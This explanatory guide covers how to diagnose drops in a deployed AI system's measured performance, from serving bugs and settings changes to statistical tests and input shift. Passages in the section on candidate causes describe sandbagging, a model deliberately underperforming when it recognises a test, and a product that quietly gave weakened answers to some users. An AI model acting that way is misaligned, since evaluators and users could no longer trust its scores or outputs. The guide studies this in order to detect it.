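# How to find the cause of a capability drop in a deployed AI system

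## What a capability drop is and what can cause one

A capability drop is a decline in how well a deployed AI system does its work. These systems are mostly large language models, which produce text one piece at a time and which companies offer over the internet, often inside a product such as a chatbot or a programming assistant. A customer whose software depends on the system, the company that runs it, or a safety evaluator who relied on its earlier score may need to find the cause of a drop, because what they should do next depends on it. For example, a server fault needs to be repaired, but if the model is hiding its ability during tests, the earlier test results may be wrong too.

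A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose one solves 400 of a fixed set of 500 programming tasks (80%) in March and, under the same product name, 350 of the same 500 (70%) in April, a gap too wide to be luck. The model may have become worse at programming, but its weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, are only one of many components that produced the 70%.

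### The path of a request

Each task starts as a text description of a bug and a folder of code. The product puts a system prompt before these, with standing instructions on things like tone, length and tool use. Then the harness, the software around the model, adds descriptions of the available tools, the contents of files and a record of the steps so far. When that record grows too long, the harness also selects what to leave out. The finished request goes to a router, which assigns it to machines. On some services, a classifier screens the request on the way and can block it or send it to a different model.

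Only now do the weights come in. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a function from a list of tokens (short pieces of text) to a list of scores, one for every token in the model's vocabulary. This function does not read or write text. A tokenizer has to cut the text into tokens beforehand, and a sampling procedure has to turn the scores into a choice afterwards. The usual procedure first converts the scores z into probabilities:

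p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting outside the weights. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at T = 1 and an 88% chance at T = 0.5. The same weights can therefore produce different text when the temperature changes. The system draws a token, appends it to the list and runs the function again until the answer is complete.

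For a coding agent, this is one turn of many. The harness reads the answer, runs any command it contains and sends a new request with the result. Because of this loop, a rare fault can affect many tasks. If 2% of requests go wrong at random and a task takes twenty requests, about a third of tasks will contain at least one bad request. At the end, a grader, usually a program that runs tests on the finished code, marks the task as solved or failed. A stricter time limit in the grader would lower the score even if the agent wrote the same code.

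The later stages can greatly affect a model's measured capability. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that diverted or refused requests on certain subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the testing company Vals AI scored it on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With the same weights, the score fell from 93.18% when a weaker model answered the refused questions to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures, and the model's rank dropped from second to 94th.

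### Capability and measured performance

Capability is easy to confuse with measured performance. Capability is what a model can do when it is prompted well, served correctly and trying. Measured performance is the score a whole system gets on given inputs under given settings. The 80% and 70% figures are both measured performance, so any conclusion about capability needs further argument.

Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models with the example of a child who fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the question's wording. A model can fail such a test for an equally shallow reason, by not answering in the required format, even though it gives the right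 answer the highest probability. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean prompting, tooling or training that brings out a model's full capability, and "under-elicitation" to mean a low score that results from doing this badly.

Harding and Sharadin make the definition more exact. On their account, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and this definition is meant to apply whether or not models can have intentions. They identify the model with its parameters and architecture, and treat the tokenizer, sampling procedure, inserted prompts and content filters as background conditions. They acknowledge that this boundary is largely a convention. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) draw much the same boundary in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*. They say an evaluation report should give the system's identity (name, version, and architecture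 where known) separately from its operational context (means of access, settings, tools, budget and hardware).

For diagnosis, it helps to distinguish the weights from the served model, which is the weights together with the hardware and software that run them and return their output. Customers only use the served model, so a fault in that hardware or software can look to them like a weaker set of weights.

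Whether measured performance or capability matters more depends on who is asking. A firm that pays for a coding agent cares about measured performance, since that is what it receives. Someone assessing whether a model could help build a weapon cares about capability, because a user with better prompts or a way around the filters might get more help from the model than the test showed.

### The candidate causes

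The developer may have replaced the weights. One product name can cover a series of fixed, dated versions, called snapshots, and a newer snapshot can be better overall but worse at a particular customer's task. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites an early demonstration by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, who found that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted substantially over several months.

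A fault in the serving stack (the hardware, numerical formats, compilers and request routing that run the model) can change a model's output even when its weights stay the same. Three such faults overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, a misconfigured group of servers corrupted the output of several models, and a compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The company's status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), later added an older model, Opus 3, to the list of affected models. Quantisation, which stores the weights or computes with them at lower precision to save money, is also part of the serving stack, though companies do it on purpose.

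A changed setting can also cause a drop. Besides temperature, many current models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before answering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes how the company lowered the default from high to medium in its coding agent, Claude Code. Long thinking had made the program seem frozen, and internal tests had found only slightly worse results at medium effort. Users still noticed the drop, and Anthropic restored the higher default after about a month.

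The same report describes two other faults, one in the harness and one in the system prompt. A harness change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, also cleared it on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Some weeks later, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. This lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

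Developers also limit capabilities on purpose. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, but Fable 5 adds classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to a weaker model and the user is notified, which is called fallback routing. Through the API, the default is a refusal. If a service began to refuse one coding task in eight, and the refused tasks were as hard as the rest on average, a score of 80% would fall to 70%. Some limits are hidden from users. At its release, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that users had no way to know. Anthropic soon made the restriction visible but kept it in place, admitting that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That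 Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, 2026).

A system can score lower because its work has become harder. One cause is distribution shift, a change in the mix or nature of the inputs. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. With three easy tasks for every hard one it scores 80%, and with equal numbers it scores 70%, even though its ability at both kinds is unchanged. Using a fixed task set rules out a change in the mix of tasks, but material the agent encounters while working, such as web pages, software packages or its own saved notes, can still change.

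The last possible cause is strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, in which the model deliberately scores below its capability to serve some end. There is some evidence that this could happen. Anthropic used a helpful-only model, a variant trained without refusals, for its biology tests, and reported in the system card that this variant tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use tasks. The company judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Considering underperformance is also weaker evidence of sandbagging than actually underperforming, and establishing intent requires separate evidence.

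### What changed, and how it lowered the score

These seven candidates are not all of one kind, and a short piece of reasoning shows how they fit together. Write w for the weights, s for the serving stack, c for the settings and x_i for everything that enters the model on task i, including the system prompt, the results of tools, any memory from earlier sessions and any retrieved text. Let g_i(y) be 1 if the grader accepts output y on task i and 0 otherwise. Over n tasks the expected score is

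S = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_y P(y | x_i, w, s, c) · g_i(y)

If w, s, c and every x_i are the same in April as in March, the probabilities P are the same too. If the grader is also unchanged, S is the same. Because sampling is random, individual runs will still vary around the same average.

The "same" system and inputs can differ from day to day, even if nobody has edited them. As Leshin and colleagues explain, the number of requests that a server processes together can alter its output, and that number depends on how busy the service is. A serving stack can therefore behave differently in a busy month even if the company has not changed its software. Many system prompts also contain today's date, so an unedited prompt is a new input each day.

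Sandbagging, where a model strategically underperforms when it recognises a test, can explain a drop over time only if something else changed. The change might be new weights with a stronger tendency to hold back, or a new cue that a test is under way, such as a line in the harness that mentions an evaluation. If the model sandbags now, and its weights and the test cues were the same in March, it was sandbagging then too. That would explain why both scores are below the model's capability, but not why one is ten points lower than the other. Holding back at random wouldn't explain the gap either, because the odds would have been the same in both months. Fixed weights don't track time or store lessons from earlier tests, so the model could carry a lesson from the first test to the second only through memory or retrieved text, which are inputs.

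An investigator has to find out what changed and by what mechanism the change lowered the score. Strategic underperformance is one such mechanism. New weights are a change, and they could lower the score in several ways, since a new snapshot might have lost some skill, refuse more often, write at such length that it runs out of budget, or recognise the test. Different changes can also act through the same mechanism. An agent that thinks too little before it edits a file may have a lower effort setting, a system prompt with an instruction to be brief, or new weights that make it stop early.

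A change made between March and April did not necessarily cause the drop, because companies change their products often and most of those changes will not affect the score. An ablation, in which the investigator removes or restores a single component and measures the effect, gives better evidence. If restoring the old system prompt returns the score to 80%, the change to the prompt caused the drop. If the score rises only to 73%, most of the drop is still unexplained.

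### Three positions of access

Who can run such an experiment depends on their access to the system. An outside user can send requests, record the responses, change the visible settings and, if the service allows it, request a dated snapshot. That is enough to establish a good deal about symptoms. During the Claude Code episode, InfoQ (2026) reports, Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which showed that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. Her account of the symptoms closely matched what Anthropic later published, although the company's report did not confirm every claim in it. An outside user cannot inspect the servers or run last month's serving stack again.

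Some evaluators have more access to a model than ordinary users do, by agreement with its developer. Anthropic's system card describes external testers who receive versions of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This access can help them tell whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it, which an outside user often has to guess. But a score from a version without safeguards describes a system the public can't use, so it may do little to explain why the public version got worse.

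The developer can in principle inspect everything, including the weights, deployment records, routing logs and harness code, and it can restore any component and rerun the tests. Even so, Anthropic needed weeks to sort out the Claude Code complaints. It could immediately confirm that its API and serving layer were sound, which narrowed the search to the product around the model. But its three changes had each reached a different share of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague general decline. InfoQ notes that many Anthropic staff were using different builds from the public one. Even when engineers tested the public build, an unrelated change to how the model's thinking was displayed suppressed the memory bug in most sessions. The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing before release, and Anthropic discovered the harm it did to performance only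 when it removed lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations.

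## Checking that the drop is real

The coding agent's drop from 400 solved tasks to 350 is too large to be due to chance. Smaller drops are harder to judge, because an unchanged system's score can differ by several points between runs. An investigator who assumes such a drop is real may spend weeks looking for the cause of random variation.

### Why two runs of the same system differ

Above temperature zero, the system draws each token at random, and one different token early on can change the rest of an agent's attempt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. They ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard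 deviation of a single run's score was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

Results on individual tasks vary much more from run to run than the total score does. One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so for more than a third of the tasks the result depended on the run.

At temperature zero the system always takes the most probable token, so in theory every run should be identical, but one model's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. On one of its tasks, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens and then worded the next step slightly differently. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

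The output varies because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A language model's server processes requests together in a batch, which grows and shrinks with traffic, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, written by Horace He in 2025, rejects the common explanation that output varies because the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order, since a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same results.

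Horace He demonstrated this by asking an open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When he replaced the relevant GPU programs with versions that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The fix increased the server's time on a test load from 26 seconds to 42, and customers cannot install it on a provider's machines.

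These differences can affect scores as well as wording. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points with the usual 16-bit numbers and zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 questions, so nine points is fewer than three answers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation with 16-bit numbers was about one point.

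### Noise from the test environment

An agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own limits on memory and processing power. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic varied only those limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Under the strictest setting, the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded its limits, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. Removing the limits cut that to 0.5% and raised the score by six points.

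Those six points had two sources. Raising the allowance to three times the specification removed most of the crashes but barely changed the score, since most of the crashed attempts were going to fail anyway. Beyond that level, the agent began to solve tasks by methods that the smaller allowance had ruled out, such as installing large software libraries. Five times the memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, adding 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they did not measure this. A slow response can cause a failure when a task has a time limit. The company advises scepticism about differences below three points unless both setups are documented and matched.

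Tasks can also break as the software around them changes. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) published repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. Nine broke because something they fetched from the internet had changed since the benchmark was built, and eight had too few resources for at least one valid solution. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% higher on the repaired set. An evaluator who ran the old tasks before and after the fetched material changed could have recorded a drop even though the agent had stayed the same.

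A task that is broken in the same way in both months can neither cause a drop nor reveal one. Such tasks may make up a large share of some tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. Missing tasks are a bigger problem because they can change the score even when the agent hasn't changed. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-Bench-Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. An agent that solves 80% of those 477 scores 80% if the evaluator leaves out the missing 23, and 76% if the evaluator counts them as failures.

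Changes to the grader are the easiest to rule out if the evaluator has kept each attempt's final files and transcript, which Anthropic defines as the complete record of a trial. The evaluator can then apply the new grader to the old work. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show when this is enough. A change in the first number means evaluators must rerun the tasks, a change in the second means they need only regrade stored attempts, and a change in the third means old scores remain valid.

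### Comparing the same questions

Suppose the tasks, grader and containers all match, and a system's accuracy on 500 questions has fallen from 80% to 76%. The obvious test treats the two scores as independent. It divides the drop by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

SE = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 500) ≈ 0.026

z = 0.04 / 0.026 ≈ 1.5

If nothing had changed, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction would be about 0.13. Most analysts would call this p-value inconclusive.

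But this formula is meant for two separate random samples of questions, one of which might happen to be harder. Here the questions were the same both times, and the individual results contain more information than the totals:

| | Correct in April | Wrong in April |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct in March** | 360 | 40 |
| **Wrong in March** | 20 | 80 |

On 440 questions the result did not change. The evidence about direction lies in the other 60, the discordant questions, of which the system lost 40 and gained 20. If the system is unchanged and solves a given question with probability q, then success followed by failure has probability q(1 − q), and so does failure followed by success. Each discordant question is therefore like the toss of a fair coin. The statistician Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea in 1947. With b losses and c gains,

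z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √60 ≈ 2.6

and p is about 0.01. An exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives 0.013, or 0.007 if the analyst asks only whether the system got worse. The same data that looked inconclusive are now fairly strong evidence of a drop. Its size is still uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval runs from about one point to seven.

McNemar's test compares two occasions, so anything that affects many questions on only one occasion can produce a low p-value. If a network failure ended 25 attempts during the April run, losses would outnumber gains even if the model had not got worse. Repeating both measurements on several days guards against this. If the older version is still available, alternating between the old and new versions on the same day is better.

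In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted the test for engineers who make a model cheaper to run and want to know whether they have damaged it. Their version is an exact test for declines only. They estimate that when accuracy is near 50% and 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, the unpaired method overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

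They tried the test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, using six benchmarks totalling 25,282 questions. Four changes that should make no mathematical difference, such as repeating the same command or using another type of GPU, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers, and the test flagged none of them. It did flag a version with weights compressed to four bits, which lost 1.7 points, and one that kept the model's working memory of the text in eight bits, which lost 0.79 points (p ≈ 0.00002). A rule of thumb that ignores drops below two points would have missed both. Another 8-bit version flipped 8.7% of answers, almost as many as the 9.0% flipped by the version with 8-bit working memory, but its gains and losses cancelled out and the test did not flag it. A high flip rate is therefore poor evidence of harm by itself.

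Kübler and colleagues conclude that the method can confidently detect a drop of 0.3%. Their example is a larger Llama model that lost 0.29 points over 20,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.025 when they pooled the benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a single test, because they flag a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 0.05, and they tried many compressed versions.

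A paired test needs the results for each question. In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of hallucinations (false statements by a model), announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude?* describes how the post became a main piece of evidence in the public case against the company. BeInCrypto reports that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft called the claim "incredibly bad science" and objected to how BridgeMind had made the comparison. An unpaired test needs the number of questions as well as the two percentages. With 500 questions, a fall of that size would give a z of 5.6, far beyond chance, but with 30 questions it would give 1.4, which could be chance.

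### How many questions, and how many looks

A test that finds no significant drop may simply have been too small. Its power is the probability that it will detect a drop of a given size. In the approximation that Kübler and colleagues use, power depends on the number of questions N, the true drop δ and the flip rate f, the share of questions on which the two runs disagree. For an 80% chance of detection with a one-sided threshold of 0.05, their formula gives

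N ≈ 6.2 × f / δ²

| Flip rate | 4-point drop | 2-point drop | 1-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 questions | 770 | 3,100 |
| 12% | 460 | 1,900 | 7,400 |
| 25% | 970 | 3,900 | 15,000 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many questions. The worked example had a flip rate of 12%, so its 500 questions were about enough to detect a four-point drop but would detect a two-point drop only about a third of the time. Tests of agents tend to need more tasks because agents' results on individual tasks are unstable.

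Questions that the system always gets right or always gets wrong can be removed, because they take compute to run and give no information about a decline. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 never flipped between right and wrong. The remaining questions captured between 86% and 89% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model produced. The shortened set is good for detecting a decline, but accuracy on it isn't comparable to accuracy on the full benchmark.

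When a benchmark has only 500 tasks, the evaluator can run it repeatedly and compare averages. At the median variability that Bjarnason and colleagues observed, detecting a five-point difference takes two runs of each system, a two-point difference takes about nine, and a one-point difference takes 36.

Monitoring a service over time also produces false alarms. Someone who tests an unchanged system every week with a threshold of 0.05 has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. They usually aren't, because each week's result is compared with the same baseline. If the baseline run scored high by chance, every later week will look like a decline, so the baseline should be an average of several runs. After an alarm, the safest response is a fresh run with the number of repetitions fixed in advance, because an analyst who keeps adding runs until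 p falls below 0.05 will eventually find a drop even in an unchanged system.

Small daily tests also miss many real drops. With a flip rate of 25%, a daily run of 50 tasks would detect a ten-point drop about 40% of the time. Pooling a week's results would raise that to about 98%, but the warning would come later.

Using many benchmarks multiplies the chances of a false alarm too. Among 20 independent benchmarks, an unchanged system has an 18% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.01 or lower. The worked example would be much less convincing if the analyst had picked it out as the worst of 20. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to reach a single verdict:

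- The pooled test adds up losses and gains across all benchmarks, and works best when the damage is widespread.
- The max-drop test takes the most striking decline and simulates how often chance would produce one as striking somewhere in the set. It suits damage confined to one subject.
- Fisher's method combines the separate p-values through −2 Σ ln(p). Three benchmarks with p = 0.10 each give a combined value of about 0.03, so several weak signals can add up to a moderately strong one.

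An analyst who tries all three and reports the lowest value has made three more comparisons. Kübler and colleagues acknowledge this and say the false alarm rate is at most three times the nominal rate.

### When the score changes but the capability may not have

Statistics can establish that a score fell, but the score may be a poor measure of the ability it is named after. The best-known case comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to four. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

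A fall of 95 points would pass any significance test. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, their reply in Normal Tech, they added 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes, and excluded those with small factors that would give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite.

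Suppose a model answers "prime" 97.6% of the time, whatever the number. It scores 97.6% on primes, 2.4% on composites and 50% on an equal mix. If it then switches to answering "composite" just as often, its score on primes falls to 2.4%, but its score on the equal mix stays at 50%. The change in GPT-4 was mostly a switch of this kind in its default answer.

Chen and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that the June version no longer followed the instruction to reason step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced that change but argued that the March version's answers had not depended on the reasoning anyway, because that version would list the possible divisors and then say that none divided the number, without testing any.

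The study's coding result had a similar weakness. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the automatic judge rejected answers that contained them. Nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study gave no evidence of lost capability, which is a narrower claim than saying GPT-4 had lost none. They also argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which developers don't repeat, while cheaper fine-tuning changes its behaviour. That argument is weaker today, since developers now use later stages of training to build reasoning and coding skills as well. For a company whose software expected bare code, the June version's drop in measured performance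 was real, and the remedy was to strip the marks or reword the prompt.

A few easy checks would have exposed both problems. An evaluator can add questions with the opposite correct answer, then measure both accuracy and how often the system gives each answer. Regrading the outputs after removing formatting distinguishes wrong code from code that failed only because of its formatting. Trying several wordings of the prompt helps show whether a result reflects the model or the prompt, a concern Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later listed as prompt sensitivity. If a small rewording restores the old score, the system still has the capability.

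### What user complaints are worth

Complaints are often the first sign of a drop, and some have been right. Anthropic traced a month of complaints to real changes in Claude Code in April 2026, and real faults also caused the complaints of 2025. Users work for hours at a time on tasks that no benchmark covers, so they can notice problems that a short test misses.

Users also complain when there is no known fault. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a wave of complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. An Anthropic representative said the company had changed neither the model nor the system that ran it. The statement left out other things that could matter, such as the product's system prompt, but the investigation behind it found no widespread problem. One explanation for such complaints is habituation. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade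 stings power users* (2026) explains that expectations rise with use and flaws become more noticeable. Willison (2023) thought this was the more likely explanation for the GPT-4 complaints, but also criticised OpenAI for changing its models without release notes.

The pattern of complaints can help separate habituation from a fault. Habituation should build gradually as each person gains experience, while a fault is more likely to start at a particular time and affect new and experienced users alike. Reports that give a date, a version and a repeatable symptom are more useful than a general feeling of decline. The number of complaints is of little use, because satisfied users rarely post and one popular post can prompt many other people to look for the same flaw. Complaints also tend to miss slow declines and problems in subjects that few people ask about.

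A user who has kept old prompts and outputs can check a suspected drop with a paired test, by running the same prompts again and having someone grade both sets of outputs without knowing which is which. People tend to remember and save their successes, and a system that solves each of 20 saved tasks 80% of the time will fail about four of them on a second try even if nothing has changed. The set therefore has to include tasks that the system failed the first time, so that the test can show gains as well as losses.

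## Measuring how much comes from changed inputs

A paired test needs the same questions on both occasions. A company that grades a sample of its customers' real requests each month gets different questions each time, so its score can fall just because the requests became harder. A benchmark score can fall for the same reason if the publisher has replaced some of the questions.

If the score on a fixed test drops when it is rerun unchanged, changed inputs can't be the cause, unless the material the agent fetches as it works has changed. If live scores fall while the fixed test's score holds steady, changed inputs are a plausible cause, though the test may cover too little of what customers do to show the drop.

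### How inputs change

Often the tasks are familiar and only their proportions change. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because some students were on winter break and partly because more casual users had signed up. Almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples.

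Sometimes a system receives kinds of tasks that were rare or absent before, such as code in a new programming language or questions from users in a new country. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with real chat prompts from 2023 and 2024. They trained small models on prompts from one period, place or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. Their headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model lost to one trained on matching prompts, not a fall in accuracy. In one case the model lost 53% of comparisons, tied 15% and won about 30%, whereas two equally good models with the same share of ties would each lose 42.5%. The study is good evidence that fresh training data helps small models, but it doesn't measure how far a deployed model's accuracy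 falls.

The task can also stay the same while its correct answer changes. Code that was correct last month can stop working because a software library renamed a function, and facts can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests of factual knowledge and found that between 24% and 64% of them had outdated official answers. One test still listed China as the most populous country. These shares are approximate because the researchers used an automated search to find the current answers, and about a tenth of the answers they checked by hand did not match the evidence the search had found.

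Statisticians call a change in the inputs "covariate shift" if the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and they call a change in that relationship "concept drift". *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) adds that prompts can shift while the model is frozen, whereas an update to the deployed model changes its performance on the same prompts. An investigator wants to separate these two effects.

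### Splitting the drop by type of task

Let p_k be the share of tasks that belong to type k and a_k the system's accuracy on that type, with a prime (′) for the later month. The score is S = Σ p_k a_k, and the change in it splits exactly into two sums:

S′ − S = Σ_k (p′_k − p_k) · a_k + Σ_k p′_k · (a′_k − a_k)

The left sum is the effect of the new mix of inputs, with accuracy on each type held at its old value. The right sum is the effect of changes in accuracy within each type.

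Suppose 70% of an agent's tasks are easy and 30% are hard, and it solves 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Its score is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 = 78%. Some months later, half the tasks are hard, the agent solves 88% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones, and its score is 68%. With the old accuracy, the new mix would have given a score of 70%, so the change in mix accounts for eight of the ten points lost and lower accuracy for the other two. The split would be the same if we calculated the effect of accuracy first, because accuracy fell by two points on both types of task. If it had fallen by different amounts, part of the drop would come from the two changes in combination.

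Social scientists have long compared populations this way, using what Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, call the Kitagawa method. The main difficulties in applying it to a live AI service are sample size and the choice of types.

If the company grades 1,000 tasks a month, the eight-point mix effect has a standard error of about one point. The two-point loss of accuracy has a standard error of about two points, so it could easily be chance. With 10,000 tasks a month, the standard error of the accuracy loss falls to about 0.65 points, and the loss becomes hard to dismiss as chance.

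The choice of types matters because the formula treats all hard tasks as alike. If the hard tasks became harder, the loss would appear as lower accuracy, even though only the inputs had changed. Sorting tasks more finely can change the result, as it did in Anthropic's data. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations, as judged by Claude, about five percentage points more often than newer users. The gap shrank to about three points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow task, then rose to about four when it also controlled for things like model and country.

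Most of the gap therefore did not come from which tasks people chose. Experienced users may write better prompts, or the people who got poor results may have left. Either way, an influx of new customers can lower accuracy within every type of task while the system stays the same. The effect is modest, since with a gap of four points, the share of experienced users would have to fall by 25 percentage points to lower the score by one point.

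Many companies can't sort old requests because privacy rules forbid them to keep the text. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe Microsoft's solution. A language model inside the protected system labels each interaction on up to 21 dimensions, such as intent, subject and expected length of the output, and the company keeps only the labels. It then compares the distribution of labels in live traffic with that in its test set. An alignment score of 1 means the two match, and 0 means the test set is no closer to live traffic than a random reshuffling of its own proportions would be. An investigator could use the same labels to compare two months of traffic. The labelling model would have to stay fixed, because a change in how it labels could look like a change in what customers want.

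Finding a shift in the inputs doesn't establish that it lowered the score. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested a tumour-detection model on tissue images from two new sites. The images from both sites differed greatly from the familiar ones, but performance fell substantially at only one site. Differences in scanners or staining can change how an image looks without making it harder to classify.

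### Reweighting, and why it needs overlap

Sorting tasks into a few types becomes crude when they differ in many ways at once. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the types with a classifier that estimates whether an input came from the old data or the new. With equal amounts of both, each old example gets a weight proportional to the probability that it is new, and each new example a weight proportional to the probability that it is old. Inputs that could have come from either period therefore count most. After weighting, both samples represent the same shared population, whose density is

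s(x) ∝ p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where p and q are the old and new densities. The drop now has three parts: the move from the old inputs to the shared population, the change in performance on that population, and the move from there to the new inputs. In the example of easy and hard tasks, the shared population is 61% easy. The three parts come to about 3.7, 2.0 and 4.3 points, so the mix again accounts for eight.

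Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. The method correctly attributed much of the loss to a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained another model only on people aged 25 or under, the method attributed the loss to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Training a new model on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

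The model stayed fixed in each of these comparisons, so a change in performance on shared inputs had to come from a change in the correct answers. In a deployed AI system, the weights, settings or servers may also have changed. The middle part then combines the effects of all these changes, and reweighting can't separate them.

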